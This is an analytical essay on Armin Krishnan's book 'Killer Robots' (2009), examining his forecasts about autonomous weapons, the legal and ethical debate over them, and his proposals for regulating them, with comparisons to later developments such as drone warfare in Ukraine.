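# Armin Krishnan's "Killer Robots" (2009) and the early case for regulating autonomous weapons

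## What is the book about, and what did it expect of military robots?

Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots* (2009), subtitled *Legality and Ethicality of Autonomous Weapons*, is one of the first books about weapons that choose their own targets. Krishnan, a security studies scholar, asked whether such weapons are lawful, whether armies could use them ethically, and how treaties might limit them. The term "autonomous weapon" now usually means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person steers and fires a teleoperated weapon, such as the Predator drone, from a distance. In 2009 armed forces had thousands of unmanned machines, most of them unarmed and remotely controlled. Weapons that fired on their own were mainly air defence systems and mines.

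Krishnan studied private military contractors before he wrote about robots. His curriculum vitae (2019) lists a 2006 doctorate from the University of Salford, with a thesis on military privatization, and the 2008 book *War as Business*, on the contracting of military services. East Carolina University's *Dr. Armin Krishnan* lists him as an associate professor. In an interview for Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), a volume from the Austrian defence ministry, he recalled noticing that many defence projects of the late 1990s aimed to build systems with smaller crews or none. He doubted at first that such systems would be much use against guerrillas and terrorists, but then decided that this hardly mattered, because the appeal of a new technology can outweigh doubts about its usefulness and people eventually find a use for a new weapon.

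The book has six chapters between an introduction and a timeline. The first covers the history of military robots and the research then under way, the second covers autonomy and artificial intelligence, and the third considers how robots would change warfare. The fourth chapter is about law and the fifth is about ethics. The sixth, "Dangerous Futures and Arms Control", discusses the worst outcomes and how to prevent them.

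Krishnan made his case in several texts, and it matters which one a claim comes from. His definition of a robot and most of his figures are in the first chapter of *Killer Robots*, which also opens the 2016 electronic edition. His boldest forecast is in a companion article, "Automating War: The Need for Regulation" (2009), in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. He was more cautious in the interview with Dabringer. He sorts autonomy into kinds in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War* (2013), an essay for the website E-International Relations. This report takes the book's forecast about artificial intelligence from a reviewer's summary.

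These texts assume some knowledge of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which is the set of treaties and customs that govern how wars may be fought. Its rule of distinction allows fighters to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so a lawful strike on an ammunition truck may become unlawful when the truck stops beside a full school. Combatants can be hard to identify. In *The Problematic Nexus* (2003), an article on unmanned combat aircraft that Krishnan cites, Klein counted most members of the regular forces as combatants, but not medical personnel and chaplains. He included irregular fighters who serve under responsible command, carry their arms openly and distinguish themselves from civilians. A machine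 that obeyed the rule of distinction would have to recognize these differences or operate only where it did not need to.

### What counts as a robot

Krishnan defines a robot as a programmed machine that can sense its environment and manipulate or interact with it. It reproduces, in a limited way, the human abilities to perceive, think and act. A simple remote-controlled device is not a robot under this definition, because its operator does the perceiving and thinking. A cruise missile does count as one, since it carries a program and no one steers it to its target. Krishnan calls it "nothing but a robot plane that is not expected to come back". The Pentagon does not class it among its "unmanned systems", because that category covers vehicles designed to return from a mission.

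The Predator is a borderline case of a robot. It is teleoperated, because a pilot flies it and a person launches its missile. But Krishnan observed that military machines of this type usually have some programmed function, even if it is only flying home when the radio link fails, and he thought this was enough to call them robots.

Krishnan acknowledged that his definition was broad, and he used "robot" figuratively for any programmed or autonomous weapon. In the first chapter, he cited a report by the military writer Max Boot that more than 40 nations were developing robotic weapons. A year later, in the interview with Dabringer, he said that more than 40 states were developing *autonomous* weapons, and took this as a sign that they expected to resolve the legal problems. This is a much stronger claim than Boot's. Developing a cruise missile or a remotely flown aircraft doesn't show that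 a country is confident about machines that pick their own targets.

Later writers used narrower definitions. Human Rights Watch (2012) also counted remote-controlled drones as robots, but it used a separate term, "fully autonomous weapon", for the machines that worried it. These either have no human in the loop, meaning no person has to approve each use of force, or have a supervisor with so little real control that the weapon effectively acts on its own.

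### Three kinds of autonomy

In the 2013 essay, Krishnan treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A machine is autonomous to the extent that it can carry out its core mission with little or no human supervision. How much intelligence this takes depends on the mission; guarding an area can require little more than firing at a predefined set of targets. He then distinguished three kinds of autonomy in weapons.

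Some weapons attack one target that a person has chosen in advance. The cruise missile is the oldest of these, and on its own it only finds and hits the target its programmers picked. Krishnan also describes a more unsettling hypothetical weapon, a tiny drone that uses facial recognition or DNA to find and kill a particular person. He classifies the drone as no more autonomous than the missile, because his classification depends on who chooses the target, however hard that target is to recognise.

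A weapon with rule-based autonomy may attack anything with certain characteristics, in a certain area, under certain circumstances, rather than a specific assigned target. The SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot that Samsung Techwin built for South Korea, is a plausible example. Krishnan told Dabringer that it could operate autonomously and controlled lethal weapons. He thought engineers could make rule-based weapons comply with the law with the right safeguards. The weakness of these weapons is that their rules are rigid, so an opponent who works them out can avoid meeting the criteria for attack.

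The essay uses "true autonomy" only for machines that learn by trial and error and so change their own behaviour. Krishnan named no such weapon, but a hypothetical example is a drone that revised its targeting criteria after every sortie until its engineers could no longer predict what it would attack. He doubted that any military would want such a weapon and expected the most advanced forces to rely on preset targets for offensive missions.

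Krishnan's scheme has aged unevenly. Much of today's target recognition is learned from examples instead of written rules, but a system can be trained beforehand and stay fixed in flight. It then has the opacity Krishnan associated with learning machines, but its behavior doesn't keep changing through learning in the field. The training material now includes footage of real combat. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, writes that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine to its library for training a military model. Krishnan's point about rigidity has held up better. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a piece on AI-guided drones, includes dummy targets among the countermeasures under discussion, and these work by matching the description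 of a real target.

### The evidence for rapid change

Krishnan argued that a revolution had begun, and his evidence was mostly numerical. The Pentagon's unmanned aircraft had gone from 50 to more than 5,000 in under a decade, and its unmanned ground vehicles had passed 6,000. About 90 nations were thought to own unmanned aircraft. The US Department of Defense planned to spend over $24 billion on unmanned systems between 2007 and 2013. In their introduction to the volume of interviews, Dabringer and John Canning, an American naval weapons engineer, give a different starting figure but describe similar growth, from 167 American unmanned aircraft in 2001 to over 7,000 in 2010.

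The growth was real, but it was in remote-controlled robots, used largely for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In the interview, Krishnan put the American Predator fleet at almost 200, a small fraction of those thousands.

His better evidence for autonomy was the rapid progress across three races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held for driverless vehicles. In 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 142-mile course, and none got further than eight miles. A year later, five finished. The 2007 race took place in an urban setting alongside cars with human drivers, and the 11 finalists had one crash between them. Krishnan still advised against exaggerated hopes for the near term, noting that crossing rough country under fire while engaging suitable targets is much harder than obeying traffic rules.

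Krishnan was less careful in describing what Congress required. He writes that US lawmakers mandated in 2001 that one-third of all combat aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of all ground vehicles by 2015. *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorization for fiscal year 2001, makes these shares "a goal of the Armed Forces" in section 220 and applies them to much smaller groups of vehicles. The aircraft goal covers only the "deep strike" fleet, which the law defines as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010 together with at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to penetrate working air defences. A third of that fleet is a few dozen aircraft. The ground goal covers only vehicles that the Army would buy through its Future Combat Systems program, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, the year the book appeared.

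Congress also asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". The definitions further down include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems too, but the armed forces could have met both goals without fielding any weapon that chose its own targets.

Krishnan probably made this error because he worked from a draft. He cited section 217 of a Senate bill, S. 2549. The provision has that number in a related bill, Congress's *S 2550*, but it is section 220 in the enacted law. The error does not invalidate his argument, since a goal for a few dozen bombers still shows official interest, but it turns a modest procurement target into a plan to remake the whole American military.

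### The forecasts and what became of them

Krishnan made his most far-reaching forecast in his 2009 article, where he claimed that robotic weapons could largely replace human soldiers in the battlespace within one or two decades, or between 2019 and 2029. The war in Ukraine comes closest to testing this forecast. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reported for Defense News that machines increasingly hold the country's front line. Most combat drones still depend on an operator, however, so it is more accurate to say that soldiers have moved back from the line than that they have disappeared from the war.

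Ukraine's motive also differs from the one in the book. It turned to machines because its enemy outnumbers it, whereas Krishnan, according to a reviewer, started from modern societies' falling tolerance for casualties and added the savings on soldiers' pay. Even in Ukraine, robots do not look able to "largely replace" soldiers in the three years left in the forecast period.

In the book's first chapter, Krishnan thought it safe to claim that the most advanced armed forces would introduce lethal military robots in larger numbers within five to ten years, or between 2014 and 2019. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a robot. His forecast was already coming true as he wrote if the Predator counts, but it was too early if a robot must select its own targets. Human Rights Watch stated in November 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and reported that some experts expected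 them in 20 to 30 years, an estimate that now looks too long.

The clearest account of such a weapon in use comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian developer of drone technology, and was relayed by Syzov from *New Scientist* in June 2026. In his account, drones flew into a designated area near Bakhmut about two years earlier and lost contact with their operators. They then searched for targets, assessed them and attacked without human intervention. People who examined the area afterwards found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyi is describing a success in his own field, however, and the wreckage does not prove which weapon caused it. Ukraine has not widely adopted the method, and its use is still debated.

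Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose a drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. They examined wreckage from several attacks, including one on 6 July 2026 in which a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and the debris killed three civilians. The investigators are hardly neutral, since their country is under attack, but they had physical evidence.

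Ordinary practice falls some way short of this. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, says that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet replace the operator completely. Autonomy often begins near the end of the flight. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko quotes an admirer of one such system as saying that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away when the human may not see it at all.

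Krishnan was more accurate about the causes of these developments than about their timing. He argued in the article that technical, economic and operational pressures would make robotic weapons steadily more autonomous. He told Dabringer that the remote-controlled weapons of the Second World War had failed partly because an enemy could so easily cut the link to the operator, and that satellite and wireless links had solved the problem "for the moment at least". Russian and Ukrainian jamming has since brought the problem back. A drone that finds its own way to the target has no link to lose, which is why LB.ua raises the possibility that electronic warfare is becoming less effective. Staffing costs also encourage autonomy. Canning and Dabringer noted that personnel are typically the largest cost over a system's life, so armies want one operator to run many machines. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine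 war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eventually remove humans from targeting altogether.

The route was somewhat different from the one he foresaw. In the interview, he imagined sentry robots building up a record of good performance on borders until armies felt tempted to use them in attack. In Ukraine, autonomy has arrived through strike drones, introduced during combat without a long record of good performance.

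According to Krishnan's reviewer, the book relied on scientists' estimates to predict robots with human or higher intelligence by 2030 at the latest. In the 2013 essay, Krishnan repeated a similar date, 2029 "or even within a decade", from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Google's Eric Schmidt, but added that machine intelligence would probably stay tied to particular contexts and never be universal like ours. The date has held up better than this qualification, since general-purpose AI systems now work across a great range of intellectual tasks and serious people defend the forecast of human-level AI by about 2030. Krishnan was less sure of such dates than his sources were. He told Dabringer that it was "extremely difficult to predict what will be possible in ten or 20 years", although his own article had made such predictions a year earlier.

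Autonomous weapons were developed without that kind of intelligence. A drone can pick out a vehicle and dive on it using an image recogniser that has no wider understanding of the war and cannot determine whether the people beside the vehicle are soldiers.

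## Are autonomous weapons already illegal, and would lawful ones be ethical?

Krishnan considered autonomous weapons legal but did not think this settled whether anyone should use them. One chapter of *Killer Robots* covers the law, and he summarised his main findings a year later in the interview with Dabringer. No treaty forbids autonomous weapons as a class, as Human Rights Watch accepted in *Losing Humanity* (2012), its report calling for a ban. Autonomous weapons therefore fall under the general law of armed conflict, including its rules of distinction and proportionality.

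In the interview, Krishnan agreed that existing autonomous weapons could not generally tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, but he denied that this made them unlawful. An army might still use them where there was nobody to mistake for a target, and later machines might choose targets better than soldiers do. He also did not think the law could demand perfect accuracy, since bad human decisions and flawed but legal weapons had killed large numbers of civilians in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He thought an autonomous weapon would be illegal only if it were "completely and inherently incapable" of complying with the customs of war. Otherwise, legality would depend on each use, and an army that sent a robot to kill civilians would commit the same crime as one that sent a soldier to do it.

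Krishnan's example of a lawful use was an attack on an armoured column crossing uninhabited terrain. A weapon that can recognise a tank does not need to recognise civilians where there are none. But he added that this scenario fitted a Soviet invasion in the 1980s, and that the fighters Western armies faced in Iraq and Afghanistan used civilian trucks and cars, and even horses. His argument therefore supported lawful use mainly in a kind of war he thought very unlikely.

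### The precedent of mines

A mine explodes when something sets it off, without any human decision at that moment. Sea mines and anti-vehicle mines remain legal, although a treaty bans anti-personnel mines. Krishnan inferred that customary law does not forbid a weapon merely because it triggers itself. States had used automated and remote-controlled weapons before, and nobody had considered this a war crime in itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

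The comparison with mines supports less than Krishnan concluded from it. States have banned mines that a person sets off, while mines meant for ships and vehicles remain legal. This precedent favours weapons that target tanks over weapons that target people. The ICRC draws the same lesson, noting that states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later prohibited them. A mine also usually stays where it is laid, so an army can fence off the field, whereas a drone may search a wide area.

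In the same interview, Krishnan called the law of armed conflict and just war theory "utterly unprepared" for many aspects of robotic warfare. This is hard to reconcile with a legal argument that relies on the ordinary rules. If those rules prohibit a robot's attack on civilians just as they prohibit a rifleman's, they are not so unprepared for robotic warfare. The two claims are compatible if he meant that the law permits these weapons by default but has not settled what counts as an autonomous weapon, how reliable it must be or who is responsible when it fails. "Utterly" is still too strong, because distinction and proportionality apply whatever the technology.

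Krishnan also doubted that a finding of illegality would stop states from keeping autonomous weapons. He said that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate and disproportionate and should be illegal under customary law, yet the nuclear powers keep them. He speculated that states might likewise hold autonomous weapons as a deterrent while a taboo developed against using them. This prediction about what states will tolerate doesn't bear on what the law requires.

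### Does custom require a human in the loop?

A weapon can be unlawful even if it breaks no treaty. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war in cases that no treaty covers. When Dabringer asked about the clause, Krishnan brought up the defence analyst David Isenberg, who claimed that military robots comply with customary law only if there is a human in the loop. On this view, the Predator is legal but a weapon that picks its own targets is not.

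Krishnan found the position reasonable but hard to apply. As armies acquire more machines, each operator will oversee more of them. The machines will make most decisions alone, and the operator will intervene only when there is a problem. The army can still claim that a human is in the loop, but that person only supervises. An investigator would struggle to establish afterwards who or what had decided to fire. Human Rights Watch found a similar problem in the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator had only half a second to veto an engagement.

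This reply shows only that Isenberg's rule would be difficult to enforce. The long use of mines is better evidence that custom contains no such rule, since custom grows out of what states do and accept as lawful.

Human Rights Watch appealed to public conscience. It cited a survey by Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who supports autonomous weapons, in which more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life. The sample was small, and Human Rights Watch acknowledged that such evidence does not create binding law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) conclude that it is difficult to call autonomous weapons illegal under existing law. They think the principle of humanity could support a requirement of human control, but warn that states may ignore a duty derived from such a general principle. The ICRC met similar resistance when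 it used the principle to argue that soldiers should sometimes capture enemies they could lawfully kill.

### The weapon and its use

The main legal argument in *Losing Humanity* is that machines cannot understand situations well enough to make the judgements the law requires. Where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers must often judge a person's intentions. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise the game and her fear, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Proportionality also requires judgement. A drone that found an enemy leader in a city would have to weigh his changing military importance against the risk to nearby civilians, which could rise suddenly if a school bus drove into view.

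Human Rights Watch quoted Krishnan's book to support its argument. He wrote that telling a harmless civilian from an armed insurgent could be "beyond anything machine perception could possibly do", and that insurgents could easily trick the robots by concealing their weapons. He was more hopeful in the interview, where he said that machines might become better than people at choosing targets.

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied within three months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is lawful, although shooting a civilian with it is a crime. Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target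 in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert. By the same reasoning, a machine that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers at all may be lawful in itself, provided that its users can confine it to places without civilians. A weapon designed for cities would need to tell civilians from soldiers.

This argument develops Krishnan's position more carefully, and it refutes the claim that existing law already bans all autonomous weapons. It does not show that a machine could handle the cases of the mother or the school bus. On proportionality, Schmitt suggested that people could decide in advance how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify, and that the machine could adjust this limit if it found many tanks together. He said only that such algorithms were possible in theory.

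Schmitt also pointed to a rule that *Losing Humanity* had left out. Attackers must choose the means that endangers civilians least, if it would achieve the same military result. An army could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon when a safer weapon under human control could achieve the same result without significant risk to its operator. But if the autonomous weapon were the safer one, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

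Schmitt thought a ban premature because no such weapon had "even left the drawing board". The ICRC now treats autonomous weapons as part of contemporary war, though armies mostly use them under supervision, away from civilians, and against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. According to its legal analysis, the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, so a commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. A commander could do this for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a drone that spends a day searching a town. The ICRC adds that a weapon whose behaviour changes through learning after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its users cannot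 predict its effects. Krishnan's conclusion still holds under this analysis, but far fewer uses are lawful than his wording suggests.

### Who is responsible when a weapon malfunctions?

Krishnan separated legal responsibility from moral responsibility. He told Dabringer that the rules for legal responsibility still had to be written. Armed forces would need regulations restricting when commanders could deploy autonomous weapons. Manufacturers would need to meet safety standards and specify each weapon's exact limitations. If something went wrong, investigators could then check whether the commander had followed the regulations and whether the weapon had worked as the manufacturer guaranteed.

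Suppose an army guards a supply depot with a sentry gun. The manufacturer guarantees that the gun recognises military vehicles in clear weather, and army regulations forbid its use in fog. One morning it destroys a farmer's lorry and kills the driver. If there was fog, the commander broke the regulations and is responsible. If the sky was clear and a defective sensor misread the lorry, the manufacturer is responsible.

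But suppose the sky was clear and the sensor worked. The manufacturer had disclosed that the gun misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand, the army had accepted that rate, and the lorry was one of the vehicles it misidentified. Nobody broke a rule, so under Krishnan's scheme no one is responsible for the death. The scheme has similar trouble if a hacker altered the software or the regulations were too lax. Krishnan said that a government would be "grossly negligent" to allow the use of an unreliable weapon, but he didn't say who would hold the government to account.

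Human Rights Watch saw gaps in accountability even where someone was at fault. Commanders answer for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it, and a programmer would be liable only for an intended violation. Victims of war, who are often poor and displaced, would struggle to sue a manufacturer in a foreign country. Punishing the machine would not help either. In his 2009 book, Krishnan had called that idea nonsensical for any robot of the following 10 to 20 years.

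Schmitt answered that a person always programs the weapon and decides to use it, and is accountable if either act amounts to a war crime. This covers deliberate and reckless killing, but not the case of the farmer's lorry. The gap is partly old, since the law does not punish a soldier for every honest mistake. But a court can ask the soldier what he saw and decide whether the mistake was reasonable. The issue is becoming more pressing. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects drones and automatically aims firearms at them. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), the law on who is responsible for a wrongful killing has not caught up.

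### Killing without risk

Krishnan told Dabringer that an ethical puzzle led him to write the book. If an army could fight without endangering any of its own people, what would justify killing its enemies? He wondered whether this would be a more humane way to wage war "or its ultimate perversion", and admitted he had not found the answer.

Krishnan's unease was partly about fairness. He acknowledged that the law does not require a fair fight and that commanders do not want one. Schmitt later added that nothing in the law obliges an attacker to accept risk. Still, Krishnan thought a one-sided slaughter by machines would look like a massacre, even if every victim was a lawful target. This is more an intuition than an argument, since artillery and high-altitude bombing already kill people who cannot shoot back, and he did not explain in the interview why robots would make this worse.

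Krishnan made a better case about what riskless killing does to the people who order it. He said that killing is very difficult for most people, particularly when they run no risk, and that Predator operators seemed to suffer more stress than pilots on combat missions. In their introduction to the interviews, Canning and Dabringer mention later air force reports that suggested a smaller effect. An army could relieve this stress by leaving the decisions to a reliable machine, but it would also remove a reason for restraint. Soldiers would become "managers of violence" who found it hard to feel responsible for what a device did. If they stopped feeling guilty, more people might die, and Krishnan considered this a moral problem even if the law allowed every killing.

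Krishnan had made a similar argument in the book, in passages that Human Rights Watch quotes. He described the natural inhibition against killing as one of the greatest restraints on cruelty in war and warned that robots could weaken it. He also thought states with robot armies might behave more aggressively, since their leaders would have fewer casualties to fear on their own side.

### Arkin's machines and the value of mercy

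Human feelings lead soldiers to commit atrocities as well as to refrain from them. Arkin saw this as a reason to build robots that obey the laws of war. According to Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book, Arkin hoped to give the robots an "artificial conscience" and thought they might behave more ethically than human soldiers. Krishnan valued soldiers' reluctance to shoot to kill, but Arkin cited it as a problem for their performance in battle.

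The central part of Arkin's design is an "ethical governor" that checks each attack before the robot carries it out. The attack must not break any rule drawn from the law of armed conflict or from the rules of engagement, which are an army's own orders about when to fire. Those orders must also require the attack. The governor then estimates the civilian harm and compares it with the target's military value. A separate "responsibility advisor" confirms beforehand that specific people have accepted responsibility for what the robot does.

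Arkin assumed that all the other necessary technology already existed, and he demonstrated the idea with a simple test program. This leaves out much of the difficulty, because a rule against shooting civilians does not help if the sensors misidentify a child with a toy gun as an armed fighter. Krishnan objected instead that a robot conscience, though it might work well, was "little more than a system of rules" and could not replace compassion or the ability to feel guilt. He mentioned the argument that nuclear bombers should keep their crews because people, unlike an algorithm, will always be very reluctant to release a nuclear weapon.

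Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a machine that followed the law perfectly could still lack restraint. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, and a machine that used force whenever the law allowed it would have fired. The two lawyers concede that their argument could be outweighed if machines greatly reduced the suffering in war, and that it would be weaker if engineers managed to program restraint.

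Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, rejects this reasoning in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in any situation where the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would, and that the state must prove that it does. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. He also argues that compassion comes with bias and negative emotions, and that sparing lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it.

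Heller's argument is more convincing where civilians are concerned. If machines made fewer fatal mistakes, it would be hard to justify human control to the civilians whom machines would have spared. But his test compares violations of the law, so it would not count Orwell's mercy, because the shot would have been lawful. Neither side counts how often soldiers hold their fire in this way, so it is hard to say how much mercy an army would lose in exchange for fewer atrocities.

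By 2013 Krishnan was less worried about the machines. In an essay for E-International Relations, he wrote that armies could of course make autonomous weapons comply with ethical standards, but that the governments commanding them were the danger. A government facing defeat might remove the safeguards, and a criminal one could use robots for a genocide that human soldiers would normally hesitate to carry out. This is a serious problem for Arkin's proposal, because the ethical governor is software that the robot's owner, the government, can switch off.

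### Targeted killing

Krishnan saw the dangers of easy killing in targeted drone strikes, which were already under way. In November 2002, an American drone killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspected al-Qaeda leader, in Yemen. Krishnan discussed such strikes in the book and explained his view of them to Dabringer.

Krishnan's first objection was that targeted killing, with or without robots, uses military force against civilians in circumstances that do not legally count as war. States had done this before with special forces, as when Britain's SAS ambushed members of the IRA. Krishnan thought soldiers, like police, could lawfully kill a terrorist who posed an immediate threat if there was no way to arrest or otherwise stop him. He seriously doubted that targeted killings had always met these conditions.

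Krishnan thought drones made the problems of targeted killing worse because they made killing so easy. He said that governments often call their opponents terrorists, and that it is hard to judge how dangerous someone is from their membership of a group or contacts with it. He feared a new type of warfare based on assassination and compared it to the Phoenix Program, the CIA's campaign in Vietnam to arrest or kill members of the Vietcong's political network. He said 20,000 South Vietnamese died in that campaign. A state with tiny armed robots or highly precise lasers might run a similar one in secret. He concluded that the West should stop using targeted killing against terrorism.

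A rule like Isenberg's would not have prevented any of this, because a person decides when the Predator fires. Greater precision would not resolve Krishnan's objection either. Even if the tiny assassin drone in his 2013 essay killed "with no collateral damage", an official would still have chosen the victim, possibly on poor evidence and without attempting an arrest.

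## How did Krishnan propose to regulate autonomous weapons?

Krishnan wanted treaties to restrict autonomous weapons, but he did not support banning them all. In his 2009 article he argued that such a ban would probably fail and might not be desirable. He preferred to ban particular types of offensive weapon and write special rules for defensive ones, before either kind spread widely. He gave many of the details a year later, in the interview with Dabringer.

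Krishnan thought a total ban would fail because the countries able to build autonomous weapons would find them too useful to give up. He cited the nuclear bomb as a precedent. Many scientists and philosophers campaigned to abolish it in the 1940s and 1950s, but the emerging nuclear powers refused. The world came close to nuclear war several times, but people learned to live with the weapons, and Krishnan hoped that cuts would eventually leave too few to threaten humanity's survival.

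States have banned blinding lasers and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are harder to ban because a country that gives them up alone may be at the mercy of one that does not. An autonomous weapon that could decide a war between major powers would be hard to ban for the same reason, but a sentry gun would not. This is a reason not to ban every type of autonomous weapon, but it leaves room for banning some, which is roughly what Krishnan's article recommended.

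### Defensive roles and limited firepower

Krishnan told Dabringer that the most important rule would restrict autonomous weapons to purely defensive roles, in places where they were unlikely to harm civilians. He gave his reasons more fully in the 2013 essay for E-International Relations. Armies had used highly automated air defences and smart mines since the early 1980s, and few people thought them more immoral than other weapons with the same purposes. These systems usually guarded places without civilians, such as closed borders and the high seas. They could not go on the attack, because they lacked mobility and endurance and needed people to switch on, refuel and reload them. An offensive weapon, by contrast, might search a wide area full of civilians and mistake some of them for targets.

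In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), an excerpt from his book, the former US Air Force secretary rejects this distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, because most weapons can serve both purposes and an autonomous air defence system can shoot at a civilian airliner. Krishnan has a partial answer, since his distinction rests on what a machine can physically do, and a gun fixed to a border post cannot be used to invade another country. But a gun on a lorry can protect an advancing army as easily as a retreating one, and Krishnan himself expected robots to move gradually from defensive roles to offensive ones. The airliner is a harder case for him because it shows that a purely defensive weapon can still kill civilians. His condition that the weapons be kept away from civilians therefore matters more than whether they are defensive. He accepted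 that this condition would make them unsuitable for low-intensity conflicts, the kind of war Western armies were then fighting.

He also wanted to limit the firepower that autonomous weapons control, so that they would do less damage when they malfunctioned or chose the wrong target. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it is hard to reconcile with his view, given in the same answer, that highly autonomous weapons would probably be useful only in high-intensity wars, where they would need substantial firepower to destroy military targets. A strict limit would rule out the weapons he thought most useful. It would also permit the tiny assassin drone that worried him, which needs very little firepower to kill one person.

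### Canning's bow and archer

John Canning, the American naval weapons engineer, proposed restricting the targets instead. Navy lawyers had told him that an unmanned weapon designed to target people would need a human in the loop. If it targeted only the enemy's weapons (the "bow" or the "arrow") and not the person using them (the "archer"), it might be allowed to fire by itself. Canning found that the armed forces already had such weapons. The Aegis system on American warships has an automatic mode, and the Captor sea mine attacks submarines but not surface ships.

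Canning wanted to go further and disarm people without killing them. His "dream machine" would walk up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. If the enemy was inside a weapon, such as a tank or warship, the machine might disable the engine or put a hole in the gun barrel. The crew could still die, but they would be lawful targets.

Krishnan agreed with Canning that weapons aimed at things were better than weapons aimed at people, and that armies should avoid lethal force where they could. He was less sure that this would work. Before a robot can disarm an enemy, it has to recognise a human shape, then a weapon, then a threat. Krishnan expected such robots to target many innocent civilians, so any non-lethal weapon they used would need to have very mild effects. Attacking tanks avoids this problem but takes more firepower, which puts bystanders at greater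 risk. Canning had also suggested a "dial-a-autonomy" function, which would have the machine call a human operator whenever it needed lethal force. Krishnan described this as a compromise and did not know whether it would work in practice. He worded his response carefully because Canning had not been entirely happy with how *Killer Robots* described his argument.

Canning's rule is most convincing for targets such as incoming missiles, which are easy to recognise and have nobody inside. It offers much less protection when the targeted weapon is a rifle in someone's hands.

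### Keeping robots from abusive governments

By 2013 Krishnan feared abusive governments more than faulty machines, because robots would carry out massacres that soldiers might refuse to commit, and would do so faster and on a larger scale. He concluded that binding the commanders of military robots with effective law mattered more than making the robots behave ethically.

Past genocides show that governments can find enough willing killers without robots, so human reluctance to kill is a weaker safeguard than Krishnan suggests. But soldiers can desert, refuse orders or warn the victims, and a robot army would remove those obstacles too.

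The same fear motivated the second priority he gave Dabringer, which was to keep autonomous weapons from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies. He proposed a "military robotics control regime" to limit the spread of military robots, as the Missile Technology Control Regime tries to limit the spread of missiles. The missile regime is an informal, voluntary association that restricts exports, and it had 34 member countries in 2009. Krishnan did not think it covered cruise missiles well enough. More than 25 countries could build them by 2010, and he named Russia, Ukraine, China and Iran among those that had spread the technology.

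Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on disarmament, explained the limits of this model in the same volume. The regime covers unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, with stricter rules for some aircraft that can spray aerosols. It does not include every country that makes or exports such aircraft, and it does not limit what its members may own. Altmann thought export controls would be truly effective only as part of treaties that bound all the relevant countries. A robotics regime would face further problems. Some of the governments Krishnan wanted to keep out can build robots themselves, and others might buy them while democratic and later turn authoritarian.

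Krishnan wanted governments to make manufacturers limit the autonomy and uses of commercial robots, so that buyers could not easily convert them into weapons. He thought this would be fairly easy technically and that national laws would be enough. He did not consider the danger urgent. Germany's Red Army Faction had apparently planned to kill the politician Franz Josef Strauß with an explosive model aircraft in 1977, but terrorists had made little use of such devices since, which he attributed to their conservative habits. However, national laws seem weak when a buyer can order from a country that has none. They also would not stop someone from assembling a weapon out of parts, and Krishnan's 2009 article had cited online instructions for building a sentry gun.

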